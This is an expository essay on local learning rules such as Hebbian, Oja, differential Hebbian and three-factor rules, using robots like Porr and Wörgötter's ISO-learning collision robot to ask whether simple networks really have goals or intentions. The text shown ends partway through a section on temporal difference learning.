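# Goals and obstacle avoidance from local learning rules, and the risk of reading intentions into simple networks

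## Local learning rules and the different meanings of "goal"

A neural network is a set of simple computing elements joined by connections of adjustable strength. Most large AI systems learn by measuring an error at the network's output and working backwards to calculate a correction for every connection. A local learning rule instead changes each connection using only signals available there, chiefly the activity of the two elements it joins. Neuroscientists study such rules because synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, appear to change in this way. Engineers like them because they suit chips that store and process data in the same place. Networks that learn by local rules can come to avoid obstacles, approach targets or sort what they sense, although nobody stored a goal in them. People who watch such a network often say that it wants something, but it is hard to tell how much they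 mean by this, partly because "goal" has several meanings.

### One robot, two descriptions

Porr and Wörgötter (2003), in *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, describe a two-wheeled robot, 16 centimetres across, that drove around a walled arena with three obstacles. It collided repeatedly at first, but in the run they document most fully, the last collision came 85 seconds after the start.

Intentional vocabulary consists of words such as "want", "try" and "know", which describe a system as having states about something. With it, we can describe those 85 seconds quickly by saying that the robot disliked collisions, noticed that obstacles come into view before they hurt, learned to expect the bump, and from then on tried to turn away in time.

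The other account describes the wiring. Switches on the robot closed when it touched something, and strong connections set in advance by the builders made it back off. Infrared range finders responded to obstacles up to about 15 centimetres away, but their connections to the motors started at zero strength, so at first their signals had no effect. A range-finder signal regularly came shortly before a switch closed, and each time the learning rule moved the range-finder connections a little further from zero. Eventually the range-finder signal alone was enough to steer the robot away, and the switches no longer closed.

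Both accounts fit the robot's path across the floor. The wiring account has the advantage that Porr and Wörgötter built the circuit and could plot every connection strength as it changed. That alone doesn't make the other account false. We can also describe a person reaching for a glass of water in terms of synapses without concluding that she isn't thirsty.

The computing elements are called units. A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it arrived through, and passes on the sum. That strength is the connection's weight. With inputs u and weights w, the output v of a simple unit is

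v = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

An input with a weight of zero has no effect, and one with a negative weight lowers the output. The robot had two such units, one for speed and one for steering angle. Each unit received ten filtered versions of each range finder's signal, for a total of forty weights that started at zero.

The robot also worked in a closed loop, a term Porr and Wörgötter use in *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* for a system whose motor actions influence its sensor inputs. Turning the wheels changes the next range-finder reading and may keep a switch from closing, so the network's output affects which events it learns from. In an open loop, an experimenter plays signals into the network, and its output doesn't affect the signals that follow.

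### Four rules

The oldest rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, the connection between them becomes more effective. The usual formula is

weight change = μ × u × v

where μ, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the pace. Khacef, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity*, point out that Hebb gave no active mechanism for weakening a connection, and the formula has none either as long as activities are positive. Worse, it feeds on itself. The output already contains the input, multiplied by the weight. For a unit with a single connection, v = w × u, and the change becomes μ × w × u²: the larger the weight, the faster it grows. If the input is always 1 and the rate is 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 passes 13,000 after a hundred steps.

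Oja (1982) observed that modellers usually dealt with this runaway growth by capping the weights or by normalising them. Normalising means dividing each weight by the combined size of all the weights on the unit, and a single connection has no way of measuring that. Oja's solution rests on an approximation. When the learning rate is small, the division has nearly the same effect as subtracting a little from each weight, in proportion to the weight itself and to the square of the output:

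weight change = μ × v × (u − v × w)

In the single-connection example this comes to 0.1 × w × (1 − w²), which is positive while the weight is between 0 and 1 and negative once it exceeds 1, so the weight settles at 1. Lecture slides from MIT show that with many inputs, the weights settle at a combined length of 1 and line up with the largest eigenvector of the input data. For inputs centred on zero, this is the direction in which they vary most. Each connection calculates its own change, but together the weights come to reflect a statistical property of all the inputs.

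Hebb's wording has a direction in it. If the first cell helps to fire the second, it has to fire first. The plain formula drops this, since it only multiplies two activities at one moment. Differential Hebbian learning, which Kolodziejski, Porr and Wörgötter (2008), in *Mathematical properties of neuronal TD-rules and differential Hebbian learning*, date to around 1985, brings order back by using a rate of change:

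weight change = μ × u × dv/dt

Here dv/dt is the speed at which the output is rising or falling. The rule works only if inputs linger, so Porr and Wörgötter passed every sensor signal through a filter that turns a brief event into a longer wave. Suppose the range finder responds a few tenths of a second before the switch closes. When the switch drives the output up, the range finder's wave is still present, so the product is positive and the weight grows. If the range finder had responded only after the switch, its wave would have coincided with a falling output, and the weight would have shrunk. Nerve cells can show the same dependence on order. In experiments that Khacef and colleagues review, a connection strengthened when the sending cell fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell and weakened when the order was reversed, while a gap of 100 milliseconds had no effect.

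Even lingering signals may fade too soon. A rat that presses a lever gets its food a second or more later, long after the relevant cells have fired. Three-factor rules bridge the gap by splitting the work in two. Joint activity leaves a temporary mark on the connection, called an eligibility trace (e below), and the mark becomes a lasting change only if a further signal M arrives while it persists:

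weight change = μ × M × e

M might represent reward, punishment or surprise, and in the brain the obvious candidates are chemicals such as dopamine. According to *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018), the weight doesn't change when M is zero, and M has no cell index because many cells share it.

The rules differ in what has to be physically present at a connection for the change to happen.

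| Rule | Weight change | What must be present at the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebbian | μ × u × v | Activity of the two units, at the same moment |
| Oja | μ × v × (u − v × w) | The same, and the connection's own weight |
| Differential Hebbian | μ × u × dv/dt | A lingering input, and the speed at which the output is changing |
| Three-factor | μ × M × e | A trace of recent joint activity, and a signal from elsewhere |

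### Whether a broadcast reward is local

Specialists disagree about whether the three-factor rules in the last row are local. Khacef and colleagues require that everything a synapse uses come from the two cells it joins. They grant that a reward signal is accessible at the synapse, but neither cell produced it, so three-factor rules violate their definition of locality. Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrain*, use a much broader definition. They count a rule as local if it uses information available at the synapse, the neuron or even the layer, including modulatory signals, as long as it does not rely on exact error corrections sent through the entire network. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) takes a position between the two, treating three-factor learning as an extension that overcomes the limits of "purely local rules".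 This suggests that three-factor rules can reasonably be called local, but not purely local.

The disagreement is partly about words, but there is also a real difference between broadcasting one signal and sending each neuron its own. A broadcast sends the same number to thousands of connections, so it can indicate that things went well but not which connection helped. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes that such a global signal is too unspecific to teach a network detailed target outputs, and describes rules in which each neuron, or even each synapse, gets its own third factor. Something then has to compute and deliver these separate signals, which is the kind of machinery that local rules were meant to avoid.

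For questions about goals, the source of a signal matters more than whether it counts as local. If a builder makes M rise whenever a robot finds food, the builder has decided what is good for the robot. Builders can also supply the goal when the learning rule is purely local. In a bachelor's thesis, *Applying Hebbian Learning in System Control for Neuromorphic Computing*, Kerssies used Oja's rule to train a one-layer network to play simplified versions of a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. Each weight change depended only on the weight itself and the two activities at the connection. But the training data supplied the correct action for each situation, so the aim of clearing the cactus came from the data. Porr and Wörgötter's robot had neither a reward nor a set of correct answers, but it did have a built-in reaction to collisions, which its builders chose.

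### Four meanings of "goal"

The word "goal" is ambiguous even before anyone applies it to a machine. *Motor representation in goal ascription* distinguishes the outcome to which an action is directed from the agent's mental state because of which the action is directed there. Simple networks require a finer distinction, which the example of heating a room illustrates.

Suppose an electric heater with no controls runs at constant power in a draughty room. The room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, at 20 degrees, say. If the door is opened for a while, the temperature falls, then returns to 20 after the door is closed. This is an end state, a state that an outside observer sees behaviour tend to reach. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has one too. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) recounts how the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define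 goal-directedness by two outward marks, reaching the same result from different starting points and holding to it despite disturbances. Nagel needed a further condition to exclude the marble. Okasha thinks that such attempts have arguably failed, because a process's behaviour doesn't determine what, if anything, the process is directed at.

A thermostat adds a set point, a value from which a feedback mechanism corrects deviations. It compares the measured temperature with the set point and switches the boiler on when the room is too cold. If the boiler breaks down in January, the room may sink to 8 degrees while the set point stays at 20. So a set point can exist without the matching end state, just as the uncontrolled heater has an end state without a set point. Engineers easily slip from this meaning of "goal" into one that implies desire. Porr and Wörgötter's *Strongly improved stability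 and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning* describes the "desired state" of a withdrawal reflex as a pain signal of zero. In his thesis, Porr calls what learning adds a new "predictive reflex", then writes that the agent can now maintain its "desired input-state". The reflex is part of the circuit, but as far as anyone can tell from the wiring, the desire was the designer's.

A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers action towards it, so that changing the state redirects the action. Okasha, who considers inner representation the most promising basis for treating goal-directedness as a real feature of the world, stresses that it need not be conscious. By the definition above, the position of a thermostat's dial is a minimal goal representation, because turning it from 20 to 22 makes the boiler work towards 22. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness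 of Human Behavior*, models true goals in much the same way, with a system that compares the goal with the world and searches for an action when they don't match. The boundary is blurred, because one could reasonably ask for more than the dial does. It can only switch one boiler on and off, and it plays no part in choosing between different ways of getting warm. But a system can have a set point without even a minimal goal representation. The collision robot's set point is the state in which no switch is closed, yet no part of the circuit holds that value for comparison. The robot retreats simply because a switch closes.

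Suppose a person in the cold room wants it at 20 degrees because her father is coming to stay and feels the cold. This is an intention in the full sense because she wants something for a reason, and the reason affects what she does. If the boiler is broken, she may light a fire or borrow a heater. If her father cancels, she may leave the room cold. She has the intention even if every attempt fails and the room never reaches 20, so an intention can exist without the end state. Not all of her orderly behaviour comes from an intention, either. Castelfranchi observes that someone who intentionally takes a walk does not intentionally bend her feet, and that stopping at a red light, once a decision, becomes automatic. He thinks psychologists often make the mistake of reading conscious or unconscious intentions into any clearly purposeful behaviour. People could easily make the same mistake about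 a wheeled robot.

### How a network learns and what it comes to contain

This subject raises two questions. The first is what behaviour local rules can produce. The second is whether we can say that a network that behaves in a seemingly purposeful way has an end state, a set point, a representation of an outcome, or an intention. Building and running a network goes a long way towards answering the first question but may do little to answer the second. Okasha gives the example of *Portia*, a spider that detours around obstacles to reach its prey and seems to scan the ground and plan a route beforehand. Experiments showed that it follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view.

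The learning rule does not settle the second question, because it only describes how weights change. Even if each connection responds only to the two units at its ends, that does not rule out a goal in the trained network. What the network contains depends on its final weights and on how its units connect to one another and to the world. If someone copied the robot's final weights into an identical machine and switched learning off, the copy would avoid walls without ever having learned to. If the original contained a representation when its weights were copied, so would the copy.

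Local rules can build internal structure that arguably represents something. Khacef and colleagues describe networks that combine local plasticity with competition between units, so that only the most active unit responds, and that form internal models of how probable different input patterns are. But learning alone does not show that a network represents anything. Kerssies's network, which handled some of the simpler games and failed on the more complicated ones, had one layer of weights leading from obstacle detectors to actions. As described, it did not need an internal state representing a cleared cactus.

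Porr and Wörgötter do make a claim about content, which is that the robot's learned pathway becomes a "forward model" of its reflex, a part of the circuit that anticipates what the reflex would have had to correct. They argue this from control theory, based on what the pathway computes once the weights have settled. The argument doesn't depend on the learning rule being local.

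## From a fixed reflex to turning before the collision

A machine can avoid obstacles without learning if fixed wires connect its sensors to its wheels. The geometry of this arrangement can produce a lot of movement that looks purposeful. The collision robot could already back away from an obstacle after hitting it, and learning only made it turn away sooner.

### Two sensors and two wheels

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with a sensor at each front corner and a motor-driven wheel at each rear corner. In the simplest two-wheeled versions, each sensor controls one wheel through a single wire. In *Planet Braitenberg*, Smart (2020) attributes the behaviour of such vehicles to the interaction between a simple control system and well-placed sensors and motors.

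A cart with two wheels turns when one wheel runs faster than the other:

turning rate = difference in wheel speeds ÷ axle length

Suppose the axle is 10 centimetres long and a lamp stands ahead of the cart, somewhat to the left. The left sensor is closer to the lamp and reads 0.8, while the right one reads 0.6. Each wire multiplies its reading by 10 centimetres per second to set the speed of a wheel. If the wires run straight back, the left wheel turns at 8 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 6. After one second the left wheel has travelled 2 centimetres further, so the cart has swung to the right, away from the lamp, by 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. If the wires cross over, the right wheel gets the higher speed and the cart swings towards the lamp at the same rate. It also speeds up as it gets closer, and will probably hit the lamp.

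A wire can also slow its wheel. Suppose each wheel runs at 10 centimetres per second in the dark and slows by 10 centimetres per second times the reading. That gives four carts, all facing the same lamp with the same readings.

| Wiring | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | Turn | Near the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed, light speeds the wheel up | 8 | 6 | Away from the lamp | Fast |
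| Crossed, light speeds the wheel up | 6 | 8 | Towards the lamp | Fast |
| Uncrossed, light slows the wheel | 2 | 4 | Towards the lamp | Slow |
| Crossed, light slows the wheel | 4 | 2 | Away from the lamp | Slow |

Braitenberg gave these wirings psychological names, such as fear and love. To make a cart avoid obstacles, a builder can replace the light sensors with range finders whose readings rise as an object gets nearer, and use the crossed wiring in which each sensor slows the wheel on the opposite side. The cart then slows near an obstacle and turns away from it.

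None of these carts stores the lamp's location or a value to compare with its readings. Like the uncontrolled heater, the uncrossed cart that slows down in the light has an end state but no set point. It stops in front of the lamp, when both readings reach 1.

The wiring fails when an obstacle lies exactly ahead. Both sensors then give the same reading, so the wheels run at the same speed and the cart doesn't turn. If the wires are crossed and slow the wheels, the cart stops in front of the obstacle and stays there.

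### Steering by adding up pushes

With more sensors, a robot can steer more finely and still do without any representation of an obstacle. *Using Attractor Dynamics to Control Autonomous Vehicle Motion* (Bicho, Mallet and Schöner, 1998) describes a wheeled robot about 40 centimetres across, with seven infrared sensors and seven sonars facing seven directions across its front half. The robot used the raw distances, whereas many path planners of the time needed a map of object outlines, which was hard to produce while the robot was moving.

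The quantity that the robot controls is its heading φ, the compass direction in which it is driving. Each sensor i points in some direction ψᵢ and contributes a push on the heading:

pushᵢ = λᵢ × (φ − ψᵢ) × exp(−(φ − ψᵢ)² ÷ 2σᵢ²)

The bracket φ − ψᵢ gives the push its direction, which is always away from where the sensor points. The exponential makes the push fade for sensors that point far off to the side, and σᵢ sets how quickly it fades. The strength λᵢ depends on the measured distance dᵢ:

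λᵢ = β₁ × exp(−dᵢ ÷ β₂)

If β₂ were 20 centimetres, an obstacle 20 centimetres away would push with 37 percent of the maximum strength, and one 60 centimetres away with 5 percent. The robot adds up all the pushes to get the rate at which its heading changes.

Bicho and colleagues say that each responding sensor specifies a "virtual obstacle" in the direction in which it points, so the number of virtual obstacles has little to do with the number of things in the room. In one of their examples, the robot drives at 60 degrees past a single obstacle, and two sensors respond, at distances of 30 and 35 centimetres. Their combined push drives the heading away from about 103 degrees. If the robot turns 15 degrees to the left, three sensors respond to the same obstacle, and the direction to avoid stays nearly the same, at about 105 degrees. The robot never groups the readings into one object, so an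 observer who says that it has noticed a box is summarising the combined effect of separate sensor readings.

The target is another matter. Bicho and colleagues gave the robot the target's coordinates, and the robot estimated its own position by keeping track of its motor commands. From these it calculated the target's direction and added a pull towards it:

pull = −λ_target × sin(φ − ψ_target)

The pull towards the goal was weaker than the pushes away from obstacles, so that avoiding obstacles took priority. Like a thermostat's dial setting, the stored coordinates are a minimal goal representation, because changing them makes the same equations steer the robot somewhere else. The robot therefore has a goal representation for the place it approaches but none for the obstacles it avoids, though both behaviours look equally purposeful from outside.

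### The dead end

In one run, Bicho and colleagues placed obstacles so that the robot first turned left and drove into a dead end, then changed direction and reached the target. It turned back earlier with the sonars, which measured up to 1.75 metres, than with only the infrared sensors, which reached about 60 centimetres. The equations have no term for dead ends, although Bicho and colleagues write that the robot detects one. The robot turned because the walls came close enough for their push to outweigh the pull of the target, and the new direction happened to lead to an open route.

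This fails in some simple rooms. One example is a U-shaped wall, four metres wide and open to the south, with the target just outside its closed northern end. The robot drives in heading north. When it comes within range of the back wall, the pushes turn it, say, to the west. Near the western wall they turn it further, until it faces south and could drive out. But now few of its sensors point at a wall, so the pushes are weak, and the target is behind it and to the left. The pull turns it left, through east, until it is heading north at the back wall again.

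The robot can repeat this circuit until its batteries run down, after about an hour and a half on this model. Its next heading depends only on its current heading, estimated position and current distance readings. It keeps no record of where it has been, so it responds the same way whenever these values recur. To get out, it would have to drive away from the target for a while, and no part of the sum gives weight to doing so.

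Bicho and colleagues claim only that their sum "heuristically" yields collision-free directions. They contrast heuristic methods with planning algorithms that are guaranteed to find a path if one exists. Those algorithms need the kind of map that this design was meant to avoid.

Learning does not necessarily solve the problem. If a rule adjusts how strongly a robot reacts to its range finders, the robot still reacts to their current readings, or to those from the last second or so. But the rule can find the strength and sign of the reactions, which Braitenberg and Bicho's group had to choose by hand.

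### How a later response moves forward in time

In isotropic sequence order learning, or ISO learning, the builders wire in one reaction and the network acquires an earlier one. "Isotropic" means that the rule treats all inputs alike. The simplest circuit has two. The input x₀ comes from the reflex sensor, such as a collision switch, and x₁ comes from a sensor that responds earlier, such as a range finder. Porr and Wörgötter pass each through a filter that turns a brief pulse into a wave that rises, swings back and dies away:

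h(t) = (1 ÷ b) × exp(−at) × sin(bt)

a = πf ÷ Q and b = √((2πf)² − a²)

Here f is the frequency of the wave, and a larger Q makes it die away more slowly. Calling the filtered inputs u₀ and u₁ and their weights ρ₀ and ρ₁, the output that drives the motor is

v = ρ₀u₀ + ρ₁u₁

This is linear, with no threshold and no branching. Before learning ρ₀ is 1 and ρ₁ is 0, so only the reflex sensor has any effect. Each weight then follows the differential Hebbian rule

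dρ/dt = μ × u × v′

where v′ is the rate of change of the output.

Porr and Wörgötter simulate the rule for one pairing of an early pulse and a reflex pulse, with a gap T of 2 time steps between them, μ = 0.01, f = 0.1 cycles per time step, and Q = 1. These settings give a = 0.314 and b = 0.544.

At time 0 the early sensor responds and its wave u₁ starts to rise, but the weight ρ₁ is zero, so the output stays flat. Its rate of change v′ is therefore zero, and no weight changes. At time 2 the reflex sensor responds and the output begins to rise. By then u₁ is near its peak, at about 0.87, and multiplying it by the positive v′ makes ρ₁ grow. At about time 4 the output peaks and begins to fall, which makes the product negative, but u₁ has already dropped to about 0.45 and is still shrinking, so ρ₁ loses less than it gained.

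Porr and Wörgötter add up the products over the whole event and obtain a formula for the first pairing:

change in ρ₁ = μ × sin(bT) × exp(−aT) ÷ (4ab)

With the numbers above, sin(bT) is 0.886, exp(−aT) is 0.534 and 4ab is 0.684. The weight rises by 0.01 × 0.886 × 0.534 ÷ 0.684, or about 0.007. If the reflex sensor responds first, with the same gap, the weight drops by about 0.007.

The next pairings add roughly the same amount each time, which brings ρ₁ to about 0.06 after nine. In the simulation, the output at that stage starts with the early pulse rather than the reflex pulse. The reflex weight decreases slightly at each pairing because the reflex pulse arrives after the early one. This loss is proportional to ρ₁, which is still tiny, and is about 0.00005 at the second pairing.

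These settings suit a gap of 2 steps almost perfectly. At 5 steps the formula gives a change of only 0.0012, and at 10 steps the change is slightly negative because the early wave has swung below zero by the time the reflex arrives. A single filter therefore works well only for a narrow range of delays. Porr and Wörgötter address this by sending the early signal through a bank of filters with different frequencies, each with its own weight. For any delay within the bank's range, some filter's wave is near its peak when the reflex arrives, and that filter's weight grows most.

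### Why the weights stop changing

Learning slows down because success removes one of the signals that drive it; the rule doesn't check whether the robot has succeeded. When the robot turns away in time, the switch stays open, so u₀ is zero and the output is just ρ₁u₁. The rule then multiplies u₁ by its own rate of change. That product is the rate of change of u₁² ÷ 2, so over the whole event it adds up to the total change in u₁² ÷ 2, which is zero because u₁ starts and ends at zero. The weight therefore loses as much while u₁ is falling as it gained while u₁ was rising.

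This holds for one filter and slow learning. For a bank of filters, Porr and Wörgötter found the mathematics too tedious, if not impossible, so they relied on simulations. When they switched off the reflex signal after 400,000 time steps with a single filter, the weight levelled off if the learning rate was 0.001 but kept growing if it was 0.01.

Porr and Wörgötter later showed how badly this can go in a simulated robot with a reflex that turned it towards "food disks" when it touched their edges. The disks also gave off a sound, which the robot could use to steer from a distance. At a high learning rate, it learned within two contacts to drive towards the disks. But its own movements kept changing the sound signal, so the gains and losses no longer cancelled, and the weights drifted until their sign reversed. The robot then steered away from the disks and never touched one again. The touch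 signal was therefore silent for the last part of the run, and learning was supposed to stop under that condition.

Their remedy was a new rule, input correlation learning, which replaces v′ with the rate of change of the filtered reflex signal:

dρ/dt = μ × u × u₀′

When there is no reflex signal, u₀′ is zero, so no weights change, whatever the learning rate. Porr and Wörgötter report that the new rule learns up to 100 times faster. However, the builder has to decide in advance which input is the reflex, whereas in ISO learning any input with a strong weight can act as the reflex.

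### The robot in the arena

The collision robot used the original rule. It had three touch switches, at the front left, front right and back, and two infrared range finders aimed 70 degrees apart. Its arena measured 240 by 200 centimetres. Left undisturbed, it drove straight ahead at about 0.45 metres per second. When it approached an obstacle head-on at that speed, it covered the 15 centimetres between the first range-finder response and the obstacle in a third of a second. Slanted approaches took longer, so the delay varied. The ten filters for each range finder covered delays of roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds.

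In a collision that Porr and Wörgötter recorded late in learning, the robot reacted to the range finder, but too weakly, so it still hit the obstacle and retreated. These early reactions changed the interval between the range-finder signal and the bump as the robot learned. This changing delay is a practical reason for having a bank of filters.

Porr and Wörgötter estimate that the robot needed no more than 20 pairings to learn to turn before a collision, with a learning rate of 0.00002. Some weights kept changing slowly after the last collision, at 85 seconds. When the robot approaches an obstacle at an angle, one range finder responds before the other, and the learning rule applies to that sequence too.

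They present this run as one selected example. They don't report how many runs they made or how long each took, only that the robot always found a solution after sufficiently long learning. They also made no comparison run with learning switched off, but this matters little for the question of mechanism. The range-finder weights started at zero, so any influence of the range finders on the motors must have come from learning.

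Most often the robot kept driving and steered around obstacles, but in some runs it learned to stop in front of one or rock slightly back and forth there. Porr and Wörgötter accept this as fully compatible with the learning goal, and they are right, because a parked robot has no collisions. Someone who had watched only the runs where the robot kept driving might have said that it was trying to get around the arena safely. The runs where it stopped suggest that getting around was never part of what it learned. It drove because the builders had set a constant forward speed.

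### The learned pathway as an inverse controller

Suppose a disturbance of size 3 is on its way to the reflex sensor. The early sensor detects it 2 seconds beforehand, but at half strength, as 1.5. To keep the reflex sensor at zero, the learned pathway must deliver an output of −3 when the disturbance arrives. It must therefore double its input, wait 2 seconds and reverse the sign. Engineers call such a device an inverse controller because the doubling undoes the environment's halving of the signal on its way to the early sensor.

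In the notation of control theory, a filter becomes a factor that multiplies the signal, and a delay of T becomes the factor exp(−sT). If P₁ stands for what the environment does to the signal on its way to the early sensor, the required pathway is

H = −(1 ÷ P₁) × exp(−sT)

Porr, von Ferber and Wörgötter (2003) conclude in *ISO Learning Approximates a Solution to the Inverse-Controller Problem* that the system learns the inverse controller of its own reflex. A shorter version of the proof in Porr and Wörgötter's *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* has two parts.

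They first show that the filters can produce roughly the right response. If the environment leaves the signal unaltered, the pathway only needs to delay it and change its sign. A single filter with f = 1 ÷ (√2 × πT), Q = 1 ÷ √2 and a weight of −2 ÷ T² does this approximately, though its response to a pulse peaks somewhat early, at 0.79T. Porr (2003), in *Sequence-Learning in a Self-Referential Closed-Loop Behavioural System*, calculated that two filters move the peak to 0.978T.

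They then ask whether the learning rule stays at such a solution, and calculate what it does after a weight is shifted from its correct value. The shift lets some of the disturbance reach the reflex sensor, the reflex responds, and the resulting weight change opposes the shift. They assume that the reflex itself is stable, that disturbances are brief and well separated, that learning is slow, and that the filters' responses don't interfere with one another. Real filters of this kind do interfere, but Porr calculated the interference numerically and found it too small to invalidate the result.

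One step of the proof is doubtful when applied to the robot. The full formula for H also has a denominator, 1 − P₀₁ × exp(−sT), where P₀₁ is the effect of the system's own output on its early sensor. Porr and Wörgötter drop the denominator, arguing that at most it shifts the timing of the signal's components. But it can do more than that. If P₀₁ were 0.5, for example, dividing by this term would add echoes at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the signal's strength, and so on. In a footnote, Porr gives a better reason for dropping the denominator, that P₀₁ is often zero. An outdoor thermometer can warn a heating system of cold weather, and the heating doesn't warm the thermometer. But a robot that turns its wheels changes its range-finder readings at once. The proof is therefore more secure for an idealised system than for this robot, for which the run in the arena is better evidence.

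### Whether the robot learns without a reward

Porr and Wörgötter stress that ISO learning uses no reward. They contrast it with temporal difference learning, a widely used method that needs a designated reward signal because the network learns from the gap between the reward it predicts and the reward it receives. In their robot, every input enters the same way and follows the same rule, and the arena provides feedback and disturbances but no evaluation. They draw on Harry Klopf, who developed an earlier differential Hebbian model and argued that an autonomous agent normally has no outside teacher to tell it how well it is doing.

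The circuit works as described, but the reflex does much of what a reward would do, because it sets the direction of the learned response. In the worked example, the change of 0.007 came from a reflex weight of 1. Before learning, the output is ρ₀u₀, so the first change in ρ₁ is 0.007 × ρ₀. If the builders set the reflex weight to −1, the early pathway learns the opposite response. With a weight of zero, the output never moves, v′ remains zero and the network learns nothing, however regularly one signal follows the other.

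In a simulation in Porr's thesis, the same rule led a robot to approach patches of light. The robot had a reflex that turned it towards whichever of its two light sensors was brighter. The patches also gave off sound, which two microphones picked up from further away. At first the robot ran into the patches by chance and then swerved towards their centres. After learning, it steered for the centres from a distance. The reflex responded to the difference between the light sensors, so it was not triggered when the robot entered a patch head-on and both sensors were equally bright. The rule had reduced the activity of a reflex both in this robot and in the one that avoided walls, and Porr's wiring of the reflex determined whether the result was approach or avoidance. An observer would say that one robot seeks light and the other avoids walls. Porr warns that the light-seeking robot appears to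 plan and to collect rewards, although it contains neither a plan nor a reward signal.

Porr and Wörgötter write that the reflex pathway replaces the reward pathway and the error calculation in temporal difference learning. The thesis states that the reflex loop "defines the goal of the feed-forward controller". Porr and Wörgötter were calling the reflex input an error signal by the time they introduced their later rule.

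The reflex gives the network information that a reward would not, because it demonstrates what to do. A penalty of −1 after a collision indicates only that something went wrong, so the network has to find a better action by trial and error. With the reflex, a bump on one side triggers a turn to the other. The network still has to learn which earlier signal should trigger the same sort of movement, and how strongly.

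"No reward" is accurate in the sense that no signal scores the robot's behaviour, but it could wrongly suggest that the robot discovered for itself that it should avoid collisions. That standard was already in the circuit, as a reflex, before any weight changed. Whose goal the reflex expresses is a separate question.

### What the builders put in by hand

In Braitenberg's carts and in the heading controller, the builders chose everything. In the collision robot, learning set the forty range-finder weights, and Porr and Wörgötter supplied the rest:

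- **The reflex.** They chose the three switches, the direction of retreat for each, and the strength of the reaction. The appendix and the thesis give reflex weights of 0.15 for speed and −0.5 for steering, while the main text of the paper says −1.
- **The forward drive.** A constant speed kept the robot moving. Without it the robot would never have hit anything, and so would have had nothing to learn from.
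- **The early sensors.** The range finders faced forwards and responded at a distance, so their signal came before the bump.
- **The range of delays.** The filter frequencies fixed which gaps between signal and collision the network could learn.
- **The starting weights.** With the range finders at zero, the reflex set the direction of learning.
- **The learning rate.** They kept it low enough for the weights to settle approximately once the collisions stopped.
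- **The arena.** Its walls and obstacles were visible to the range finders, so the early signal was a reliable warning. If the robot had met an obstacle that its range finders couldn't detect, it would have had only the reflex to fall back on.

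## Learning from a signal that rewards, punishes or stops

The collision robot's reflex already turned it the right way, but in most tasks a learner has less help. A chess player who loses a game isn't told which move was to blame. A plain Hebbian rule can't use information about the outcome, so a network that happens to turn left at a wall becomes more likely to turn left there again, whether or not the turn helped. For a network to favour useful actions, its weight changes have to depend on what happens after it acts, which may be a reward, a penalty or just the end of a stimulus.

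### An agent that learns from its score

In 2006, Kühn and Stamatescu, in *Learning with incomplete information*, described a simulated agent on a board of 10 by 11 squares with walls and obstacles. It starts in the middle of the bottom row and moves one square at a time until it reaches the top row or has used up 100 steps. Its 20 input units record whether each of the four neighbouring squares was free or occupied at each of the last five steps. Four output units stand for the four directions, and the agent picks direction k with probability

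p_k = exp(βh_k) ÷ (sum of exp(βh) over all four directions)

where h is a unit's activation and β sets how random the choice is. If β is 1 and one unit stands at 2 while the others stand at 0, the agent goes that way 71 percent of the time.

The weights change in three ways. After every step, a Hebbian change strengthens the link between the current inputs and the chosen direction. If the agent hits an obstacle, an immediate penalty weakens that link. At the end of the path, a score based on the total number of steps readjusts the links for the whole path.

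It isn't obvious that this should work, since the score doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Kühn and Stamatescu analyse the principle in a simpler task, in which a one-layer network sorts random patterns into two classes, in batches of ten. The network first strengthens its own answer to each pattern, right or wrong. It then receives the fraction e of wrong answers in the batch and partly undoes all ten changes by the same proportion. If λ is the strength of the first phase relative to the second, the net result for each connection is

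weight change ∝ (λ − e) × (sum of output × input over the batch)

Suppose λ is 0.25. After a batch with two mistakes, e is 0.2 and all ten associations gain 0.05, including the two wrong ones. After a batch with five mistakes, all ten lose 0.25, including the five right ones. But each wrong answer raises e for its batch, so over many batches wrong associations fare slightly worse than right ones.

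A small change in the balance between the phases can make learning fail. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network learned the rule perfectly with λ at 0.125. At 0.120, its error fell for a while and then jumped back to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Larger values are safer but slower. By the paper's formula, halving the error takes about 6 times as many patterns when λ is 0.125 and 32 times as many when it is 0.25.

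The first phase is purely local because each connection uses only the activity of its own two units. In the second phase, each connection also needs the score, which comes from outside, so learning is no longer purely local. Each connection must also keep or recover a record of what it did earlier on the path. Kühn and Stamatescu call this recovery "replay" and compare it to activity seen in rats on running tracks. In their simulations, the network still learned when it had only a 50 percent chance of replaying each association. In the three-factor rule, the record is the eligibility trace and the score is the broadcast signal.

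The agent found good paths quickly and learned three boards in succession without having its weights reset. In another test, Kühn and Stamatescu switched between two mirror-image traps every 120 runs. The agent coped much better when the positions of small obstacles, which did not block the way, indicated which side of the trap was open.

The modellers write that the agent "identifies" goals, "realises" that obstacles are impenetrable and "recognises" clues, with all three verbs in quotation marks. "Recognises" is fairly close to the mechanism, in which a record of the last five steps lets an earlier obstacle influence a later turn. "Realises" means only that the penalty has lowered the weights from "occupied" inputs to the corresponding moves. "Identifies goals" is the strongest claim and the least supported, because none of the 20 inputs marks the top row and the run ends when the agent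 gets there. The top row matters only in the score calculation, which the modellers wrote. If they had scored arrivals at the right-hand wall instead, the same rule would have trained the agent to go right.

### Predicting a reward or silencing a reflex

The board agent has to wait until the end of a path for its score. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, provides corrections along the way by comparing each prediction of reward with the next:

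δ = r + γ × v(now) − v(one step ago)

weight change = μ × δ × u

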